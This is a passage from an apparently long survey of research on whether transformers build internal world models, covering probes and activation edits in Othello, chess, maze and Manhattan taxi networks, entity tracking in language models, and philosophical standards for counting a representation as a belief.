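A researcher who tries enough sets of labels may find one that a probe can read by chance, or one that only correlates with what the network uses. In Othello, the edits guard against this, since adding the "mine" direction changed the predicted moves as the rules require. Late in a game, though, the correct legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network also has shortcuts for finding moves without first computing the full board.

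### Chess and mazes

Random games have no players with plans or abilities, so they lack much of the complexity of real data. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the linear method had also worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the set of human Othello games was too small, and instead trained transformers on 16 million human chess games. The networks read the games one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character.

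The larger network, with 50 million parameters, chose legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for a network with random weights. Following the Othello result, Karvonen trained separate probes for white's and black's moves.

For the edits, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network used its record of the board, it should now choose a move that would be legal without the piece. The share of such moves rose from 40.5 to 92.0 percent. As a side effect, deleting one pawn made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

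The network also represented the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board but helps predict the next move in human games. A linear probe could distinguish weak players from strong ones with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a random network. Karvonen then computed the difference between average activations in games by strong and weak players and used this "skill direction" to change how well the network played. Adding it helped most in games that began with 20 random moves, possibly because the network represented the players in those games as weak. Its win rate in them against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. From the normal starting position, adding the direction raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9 percent.

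*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained only to solve mazes. A maze doesn't change while the network solves it, so the experiment concerns how a network builds a map from text, not how it updates one. The input lists pairs of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, then the start and the goal. The network writes out the path.

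Attention heads copy information between tokens. In the first layer, some of them combine information about the two cells of each pair at the semicolon that follows. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations at these semicolons and found features that correspond to individual connections. Switching on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked could make the network plan a path through it. Adding connections this way generally worked better than removing them.

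Two networks that solved the mazes about equally well stored the map differently. One had a single feature for each connection, while the other combined a feature for the connection with a general one that was active at every semicolon. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such networks along a probe's direction failed because the edits also disturbed the general feature. Researchers using an autoencoder don't have to guess the form of the representation in advance, but Spies and colleagues still needed labelled examples to work out which features represented which connections.

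### Connecting names with properties

The game networks each learned one small world with fixed squares or cells. A general language model has to handle unfamiliar people and objects, and work out from the text which properties belong to each. "Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in France" contains the same concepts as "Greg lives in France and Laura lives in Italy", so a list of active concepts would be the same for both. The model also has to connect each person to the right country, which researchers call binding.

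Feng, Russell and Steinhardt developed propositional probes to read out such connections. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that one probe detects names in the activations, another detects countries, and a third, the binding probe, determines which name goes with which country. Together they produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The binding probe relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that when a model binds two things, their activations share values in a particular subspace (a set of directions). Suppose, for simplicity, that this subspace has two dimensions. The activations for "Greg" and "Italy" might both contain the tag (1, 0) there, while those for "Laura" and "France" contain (0, 1). The dot product of two tags is then 1 if the pair belongs together and 0 otherwise. The tags don't encode anything about Greg or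 Italy themselves, so a model can reuse them for any names and places.

This kind of readout could help when a model's answer is misleading. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and the model answers "France", the decoded statement can help show whether the model linked Greg to the wrong country or linked him to the right one and still answered wrongly. But *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the probes can only find the kinds of statements the researcher has prepared for. If nobody has trained a probe for occupations, the readout won't include Greg's job.

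### Shuffled cups

Binding lets a model represent who has what at one moment, but the bindings change as a story proceeds. A shuffling puzzle is the most direct test of whether a model updates them. Three cups hide the objects A, B and C, and the text lists which positions to swap. The instructions never name an object, so the model can't solve the puzzle by finding where an object was last mentioned.

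A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a new layer for every swap in a long list. But it could combine the swaps in groups before applying them. Take the list "swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 3, swap 1 and 2, swap 2 and 3". The first two swaps turn A B C into B C A, which shifts every object one place to the left, with the first wrapping around to the end. The last two have the same effect, so the four together shift every object two places and give C A B. Combining neighbours in pairs takes two rounds for four swaps, three for eight and ten for 1,024.

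*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) in which models fine-tuned on permutation problems did combine the changes through their layers. It also cites several studies in which models got around the limit on layers by writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap can read its own text instead of keeping the whole calculation in its activations.

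### Objects in boxes

Tang and colleagues tested whether general language models do anything similar with ordinary sentences. They used CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, all released in 2024 or earlier, without training them for the task. Each text listed the contents of seven boxes, then described objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

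If a model kept a running record of all the boxes, a probe at the last word should be able to locate every object. For CodeLlama, linear probes placed the mentioned objects in the right box less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent by chance. Probes that only detected whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If the model applied the changes one after another, that box's earlier contents should have become readable at earlier layers than its final contents, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models don't update a record of the boxes as they read, but collect the relevant information in parallel once the text specifies which box matters.

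These probes might also have looked for the wrong concepts, as in the Othello case. But Tang and colleagues also traced how the models reach their answers. When a sentence puts an object into a box, attention heads pass along the object's position in the text, and later heads use this position to find the object and copy its name. When a sentence removes an object, the model marks the object's name with what they call a "remove tag", which makes that object a less likely answer.

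They confirmed this by editing the activations. Erasing the tag at the object's name made the removed object reappear in the answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag therefore means "removed", not "removed from Box 2". Each object appeared only once in the original test texts, so both meanings led to the same answers and the problem didn't show.

Tang and colleagues then wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the difference matters:

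| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text removes "the hat" from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

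Erasing the tag restored the object in 59 to 74 percent of the failures in the first two situations. It helped in only 24 percent of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right. Llama, the larger model, rarely failed with the peach, so it must have some way of taking order into account.

The models in the permutation studies worked through changes layer by layer, but these models did not. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because every sentence about the boxes names the object it affects, so a model has little need for a running record. The same strategy could handle the first three sentences about Ana and Ben. The fourth moves the key without naming it, so it contains no word for the key that the model could mark.

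## Can a model represent its world accurately and still fail?

CodeLlama got the boxes wrong because of how it had stored the information. A network can also give wrong answers when it has stored the right information. The most detailed dispute about this concerns a transformer that predicts the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. One group concluded from the network's output that it had no coherent street map. Two years later, another group examined the network's activations and found an accurate map.

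### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa's team turned records of real taxi rides into routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move, such as N or SW. The data never included the map itself. The team trained separate networks on three kinds of route:

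- shortest paths between two intersections;
- noisy shortest paths, which they computed after randomly changing the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic;
- random walks, which wander through the streets.

All the networks did well by ordinary measures. On new pairs of origin and destination, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97 percent of the time.

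But a network can choose legal moves without a map of the board. A version of Connect 4 could have seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, with players dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns usually fill up only near the end of the game.

A tester may therefore need a long continuation to tell two states apart. In the taxi world, a state is the current intersection together with the destination. Vafa's team look for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. They say that a network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 0.01. They score their compression and distinction tests as follows:

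- Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after a route to the first state and rejects after a route to the second.
- Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the network's output that correspond to real differences between the states.
- Compression is 1 for a pair of routes to the same state if the network accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.

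| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network was almost perfect at telling different states apart, but it failed half the compression tests.

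Vafa's team then tried to draw the map implied by this network's output, using routes it generated between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept the true intersections and added a false street only when it couldn't fit a route to the map without one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. A few random errors would not have produced this, because when the team corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one.

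The detour test replaced some of the network's moves with the legal move that the network ranked lowest. A legal way to reach the destination always remained. The table shows how many routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

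Vafa's team concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City" and blamed the networks' incoherent maps for the failures after detours.

This conclusion combines two claims. The first is that the networks failed to recover the world. They did fail by the team's definition, under which a network recovers a world if it accepts exactly the legal sequences, whatever it represents internally. The second is that the networks contain incoherent maps. The team infer this from the networks' output, and it is the claim that later work disputes.

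### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network. For each intersection, they computed a difference-in-means direction by subtracting the network's overall average activations from its average activations at that intersection. At layer 18, comparing new activations with these averages identified 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

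To find out whether the network uses these directions, they tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. They drove the taxi to X, then subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the one for T. If the network relies on the encoded position, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93 percent of 200 scenes, compared with 0 percent without the edit and 8 percent with the directions of random intersections. For 94.0 percent of the 4,202 intersections they could test, the edit worked in more than half of the intersection's scenes.

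An accurate map must also include the streets that connect intersections. Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe for each compass direction to predict from the model's current activations which intersection a move in that direction would reach. For intersections left out of the probes' training, the probes were right for 89.2 percent of legal moves. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 0.03 percent, so the street information almost certainly came from the activations rather than from the probes.

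Unlike the language models in the box experiments, this network keeps a running record of the taxi's position. When the researchers erased the position information from earlier tokens, their accuracy at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Erasing the directions for the earlier moves had little effect. The network also has what they call a goal compass, a circular representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. After they removed it, the network reached 23 percent of distant destinations, down from 94 percent, but more than 99 percent of its moves were still legal.

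### How the taxi gets lost

The rides used to reconstruct the map were unlike the training rides. The origin and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Because the network imitates random walks, it also took indirect routes. It had often made at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, which almost never happened in training. Such states made up 5.4 percent of those it visited in the test but accounted for 57 percent of the illegal moves.

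Beckmann and colleagues explain these errors by superposition. The network stores 4,516 intersection directions mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. Suppose the directions for intersections A and B have a cosine of about two thirds, which is typical for nearest neighbours. If the taxi is at A and its position signal has strength s, a readout for A gives s and a readout for B gives 2s/3. B's readout exceeds A's only if noise raises it by more than s/3 relative to A's. That threshold is 160 when s is 480, but only 80 when s is 240. The position signal weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, while the noise grows with the number of moves. If B's readout becomes the higher one, the network may choose a move that is legal at B but not at A.

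In about a quarter of the illegal moves, a wrong intersection that overlapped with the right one had become the most active. In another quarter, the right one was still the most active, but others also influenced the choice. Most of the rest involved either a more general breakdown of the position signal or a feature that makes the network stop. Removing the noise at layer 18 just before an illegal move reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the type of failure.

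Most confusions do no harm because of what Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. An affordance is an action that a situation permits, here a legal move. The network represents intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions, even if they are far apart in the city. If it confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and the positions from earlier in the ride can help it recover its location.

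The researchers also question what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same state that they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes. A pair fails if any of 30 continuations contains an improbable move, and a distant destination makes the continuations longer, which gives the network more chances to get lost. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the same routes lowered the average score from 0.98 to 0.17. A low compression score therefore does not show that the network confuses the state at the start of the continuation.

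As a final check, they added the true intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success in the hardest detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Later layers can therefore use a clear position signal, but the network did not produce this one itself, since the researchers worked out the taxi's position from the real map. More than a quarter of the rides in the hardest detour test still failed, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

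The other taxi networks do much worse on the same internal tests:

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Street transitions recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
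| Success in the hardest detour test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The low scores in the first row depend partly on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the method of averages. But teleporting along the probe's directions worked even less often than along the averages, so there is little evidence that the network relies on an accurate map. The original verdict about this network may well be right. The same network found the shortest path on 97 percent of new trips, which suggests that a goal compass and regularities in the training routes can be enough for ordinary trips.

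A network can also drive better without a more accurate map. A smaller network trained on random walks scored about as well as the large one on most of the internal tests but completed 77.5 percent of the detour rides. It had trained on its data six times instead of once, which may be why it lost its place less often.

### Planets and forces

An accurate representation should also help a network learn new tasks in the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) base a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network on a small new data set whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then examine how it generalizes to other inputs. They call the test an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to generalize from its data in some ways rather than others.

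In the five-cell corridor, a tester could give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and train the string reader on the labels of some strings. After repeating this with many random labellings, the tester would compute two scores:

- the share of string pairs ending in the same cell that get the same answer;
- the share of string pairs ending in different cells that get different answers.

A learner that tracks all five cells and sees a label for each scores 1 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second, since two random labels differ half the time. A learner that only distinguishes cell 4 from the rest, which is all the original yes-or-no question requires, also scores 1 on the first measure. But it can separate only four of the ten pairs of different cells, the ones that include cell 4, and it separates those half the time. If all the pairs are equally common, its second score is 0.2.

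Unlike an ordinary probe, this test does not depend on the researcher's choice of labels. Describing a board as "black and white" or as "mine and yours" gives the same states once the player to move is fixed, so the test result is the same either way.

The best-known experiment concerns gravity. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer to predict their positions, which it did accurately even for solar systems that it had not seen. They then trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force has the size

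F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and found laws of gravity that made no physical sense and varied with the part of the data they used.

This result is evidence against the network having one particular world model, Newton's. Kepler predicted orbits accurately by describing them as ellipses, without any concept of force, and a network that did the same might also learn forces badly. Its model of where planets go would be accurate but would not transfer to every question about them. But the changing formulas are evidence that the network did not apply any single law of force to the new task.

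The failure may also depend on how the researchers set up the training. *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from 2026, points out that splitting positions into tokens can give nearby points in space unrelated representations. It proposes, among other changes, predicting positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens. If the failure does depend on the setup, the experiment is evidence about one way of training transformers on orbits, not about what transformers can learn in general.

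Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello and on lattices, which are regular arrangements of positions. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the systems succeeded on the simplest examples but got worse quickly as the examples became more complex. Their inductive bias was towards the set of legal next moves, so they tended to treat two states alike if both allowed the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, but that network also represented each intersection with its own direction. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still have a finer map. But Vafa and colleagues found that networks with a stronger bias towards the true state did better when they learned new tasks that depend on it.

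### Playing against a chess network

A tester can also search for situations where a network fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines a network as sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one legal sequence that the network follows with an illegal move proves it unsound.

One study trained 24 chess networks and had an adversary play White against them. The adversary makes only legal moves and succeeds when the network makes an illegal one. The strongest version checks each of its legal moves and picks the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

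On ordinary games, the networks trained on the largest data sets chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. A network that made independent errors on one move in 1,000 would play 75 moves without a mistake in 93 percent of games. But a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97 percent of games against the strongest adversary and in 67 percent of games against an opponent that played at random.

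A network trained on 16 million human games made illegal moves in only about 38 percent of games against the same adversary when the games started with moves from its training data, but in 86 percent when they started with 60 random legal moves. Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable in games longer than those in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity see this as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract record of the board, which would work for games of any length.

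They then examined the networks' internal representation of the board more directly. One adversary, which tried to make a linear probe misread the board, was surprisingly weak. It provoked some illegal moves, but in the networks with the most training data, at most 19 percent of those moves were legal on the board that the probe read. In the other cases, the network chose the move even though its activations contained enough information to rule it out. This resembles the taxi network's problem, in which correct information had too little influence on the output.

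Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that the board read by the probe has no causal role in most of their networks, which seems too strong. They compared the directions in which small changes to the last layer would affect the probe with those that would affect the next move, and found them nearly perpendicular. They did not edit the board and observe the effect, as Karvonen did. Only the final readout follows the last layer, so no later layer could use a board found there. A network could use the board in earlier layers to choose a move and still give this result.

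### Othello as a collection of local rules

Othello-GPT has become a test case for whether an accurate record of the board implies a general understanding of the game. The edits to its activations are strong evidence that it uses this record. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Karvonen and three others, 2024) describes the network's computations as many separate rules, which Balogh and Jelasity cite as evidence that its world model is fragmented.

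Othello shows how such a collection could work. One local rule, for example, lets a player move to B4 if C4 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds one of the player's own. Other rules cover longer rows of discs, other directions and other squares. On an eight-by-eight board, at most 1,036 such rules would cover every legal move. A network that had them all would play legally in every position as long as its record of the board was right, even though it contained no general rule that a move must trap discs in a straight line.

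The local-rules account therefore doesn't contradict the edits to the board, because many narrow rules can use and update a single accurate representation of it. But the account gives reason to doubt that the network will be right in unusual positions. If one rule is missing or only approximate, the network can make a mistake in one corner of the board while handling the same pattern correctly elsewhere. A person who knew the general rule would be unlikely to be inconsistent in this way.

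*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* found that training data made a large difference for the original Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games failed these tests, even though the two had scored similarly on the usual measures. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so many local rules may rarely matter in their games. Taxi networks trained on random walks likewise did better than those trained on shortest paths.

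### Grids learned from a prompt

The taxi and game networks learned their worlds from many training sequences. A language model can also learn a small world from its prompt. Suppose a researcher puts 16 unrelated words on the squares of a four-by-four grid, then moves randomly from square to neighbouring square, writing down the word on each square visited. As the model reads more of these words, its activations for words on neighbouring squares become more alike.

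Researchers measure this with a quantity called normalised Dirichlet energy, which divides the squared distances between neighbours by those between all pairs:

E = Σ_neighbours ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ_all pairs ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation vector for word i. The grid has 120 pairs of squares, of which 24 are neighbours. If the activations are unrelated to the grid, E is about 24/120, or 0.2. If they copy it perfectly, E is 24/640, or about 0.04.

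*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could use the grids they had represented. The models could continue a walk when it was already part of their own reply. But they struggled to name a legal next word when the walk was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. Their activations mirrored the grid equally well in both cases.

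In a harder task, the prompt continued with pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the small grid, accuracy was only about 40 percent. Some models scored over 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so failing to work out the rule can't fully explain the low accuracy. The activations also reflected the grid less well when the same words appeared in the examples. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert, meaning that researchers can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

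GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models again had no trouble once the prompt gave the coordinates.

A model may fail to use a representation with one prompt but use it with another. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples and answer, before the question. The words were in different places in each demonstration, so a model could not simply copy an answer from one of them. The demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models. Lepori and colleagues had found that demonstrations did not help much, but they used at most three, all with the words in the same places.

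Probes could read the grid about equally well with or without the extra demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not make its representation more accurate. But the representation moved to different directions in the activations, so probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then compared the damage from erasing the grid from the activations with the damage from erasing random directions. The difference was larger with demonstrations, which is evidence that the demonstrations led the models to use the grid more.

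They describe this use as still partial, and say that shortcuts account for some of the improvement. For example, no two words have the same answer under the rule, so a model could rule out answers that the examples had already used. But the result weakens any general claim that language models can't use what they represent from a prompt. A failure may show only that the prompt did not lead the model to use what it had represented.

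### What behaviour and activations can establish

A single illegal chess move proves that a network is unreliable, whatever its activations contain. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the network lacks a world model, has lost track of the current state or has failed to use what it represents. These failures need different repairs. A network without a world model needs better training data, while the box models need a different way of recording that an object has moved.

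Probes and edits can't show by themselves how reliably a network will use its map outside the situations tested. The linear probe found the right intersection 91 percent of the time in a network that almost never coped with frequent detours. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position almost perfectly on ordinary rides, but the earlier behavioural tests revealed that the network gets lost on long, wandering ones. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* proposes combining behavioural tests with deliberate attempts to bring out what a model can do. The taxi case suggests combining behavioural tests with studies of activations too, because an accurate map is a reason to expect good driving only on the kinds of ride where researchers have checked that the network can keep track of its position.

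## When does a representation count as a belief?

The taxi network represents the taxi's position, and editing that representation changes the network's next move, but hardly anyone would conclude that the network believes the taxi is on Broadway. People are more inclined to attribute beliefs to a language model because it writes sentences, and they usually treat a sincere sentence as a sign of what its author believes. But a language model writes by predicting text, and it could correctly predict a sentence that it represents as false.

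Suppose a model reads a flat-earth newsletter that breaks off after "The earth is". A good model gives "flat" a high probability. It might be 98 percent sure that the author believes in a flat earth, and expect such an author to write "flat" here 95 percent of the time and any other author 1 percent of the time. Then

P("flat" | text) = 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.93

None of these numbers is the model's credence, or degree of belief, that the earth is flat. If that credence fell from one half to zero, the result would still be 0.93.

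Token probabilities differ from credences in honest text too. After "The capital of Australia is", a model divides its probability among "Canberra", "the" (as in "the city of Canberra"), "not" (as in "not Sydney") and every other continuation. It could give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and still have a credence of 0.99 that Canberra is the capital.

A model may also represent how commonly people assert a claim. That can differ both from how likely the words are in a particular text and from whether the claim is true:

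| Text so far | Next word | Likely in this text? | Claim commonly asserted? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atlas: "The capital of Australia is" | Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A self-help book: "We use only ten percent of our" | brains | Yes | Yes | No |
| A flat-earth newsletter: "The earth is" | flat | Yes | No | No |
| A page of worked sums: "713 divided by 23 is" | 31 | Yes, if the model can divide | No | Yes |

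A belief is a state that represents a claim as true and leads the system to speak and act accordingly. To find one in a language model, researchers need a state that matches the last column even where the other columns differ from it.

### The sceptics

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction."

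Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, but humans still came to track the truth in some areas. Similarly, a model might predict the next sentence of an atlas better if it represents which claims are true.

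This reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have none. A sceptic can argue that a model could predict most text just as well from a record of what each kind of author tends to assert. The training that turns a model into a chatbot doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this training rewards true answers, but Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. Both can be right, since raters can reward only what seems true to them.

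Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) offer a different sceptical argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that a language model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "the earth is round" hasn't stated that the earth is round, and its sentence can't express a belief. But the argument is only about a model's outputs, so it doesn't settle what the activations represent.

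One can also question the premise about intentions. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and steered the wording towards that rhyme. This is some evidence of planning, but planning a rhyme is very different from intending to tell somebody something.

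### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work well on language models. For example, an economist can pay people for forecasts by the Brier score. Someone who announces a credence of x loses (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. If the person's real credence is p, the expected loss is

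p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

This is smallest when x = p, so honesty is the best strategy. A language model can't collect the money, and the incentive might not affect its answers.

**Accuracy.** A probe's readings of the representation should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If the probe reads credences, the Brier score can measure their accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why language models perform so well. They also draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that an interpreter must start by assuming a speaker's beliefs are largely true.

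A test of whether a probe detects truth can include only settled claims, which rules out "humans have free will." On settled claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to check online, so a probe can pass by detecting one of those instead. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the data for a probing method by Azaria and Mitchell, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

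**Coherence.** The readings should be consistent with each other. Credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, "A and B" should never get a higher credence than A alone, and rewording a claim shouldn't change its credence. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the credences in the two answers should still add up to 1.

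A record of what people commonly assert fails this test. Hardly anyone asserts that 713 divided by 23 is 31, and hardly anyone denies it, so the readings for the statement and its negation would both be low. But a record of what is true according to the flat-earth newsletter could pass, because an imaginary world can be consistent, so coherence alone can't identify beliefs.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading a representation work across different subjects. A representation would fail this test if "true" lay along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for arithmetic, even though two separate probes could read it perfectly. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

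They admit that requiring uniformity across subjects is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked the truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. But researchers would need known answers to train a new probe for each subject, so they couldn't find out what the model believed about a subject where nobody knows the answers. Better methods could also allow more models to meet the standard. For example, if models evaluate complex sentences at later layers than simple ones, a method that chose the right layer for each sentence could count as uniform.

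**Use.** The model should rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, the representation was guiding its advice. A direction that a probe can read but the model does not use fails this standard.

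It is often hard to say how editing a representation should change a model's output. The expected change is clear in some cases. For example, if an edit changes "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, and lead them to say different things, so researchers need some idea of the model's goals to test properly whether it uses a representation as a belief.

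Together, the standards exclude much more than any one of them alone. The newsletter's imaginary world meets the coherence standard but not the accuracy standard. A representation of what most Westerners believe is harder to exclude, because it is mostly accurate, roughly coherent, and applies to every subject. To distinguish it from a representation of truth, researchers would need questions on which the model has good evidence that most Westerners are wrong.

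### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes five conditions for representation from existing philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

The information condition makes false beliefs hard to explain. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given that state, so a state can never carry false information. Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about during learning. If the string reader's activations formed a certain pattern during training only when the walker was in cell 4, that pattern represents cell 4. If the pattern later appears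 after a long string that leaves the walker in cell 3, the network misrepresents the walker's position.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. One weakness of their case is that the evidence for different conditions comes from different networks. Their main example of a representation that carries information comes from Othello-GPT, while their evidence for structure comes from studies of colour and direction in language models. The combined evidence makes it likely that language models can represent the world, but it doesn't show that any single representation in a chatbot meets all five conditions.

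Goldstein and Levinstein think a belief also requires a disposition to act. Someone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry will tend to take an umbrella. A chatbot acts mainly by writing, so the question is whether its writing is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. They think language models' behaviour in games suggests that the models can form plans, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They therefore leave open whether language models have beliefs, though they think the models have robust representations.

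### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists define belief by a system's behaviour, regardless of its internal structure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition by Goldstein and Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

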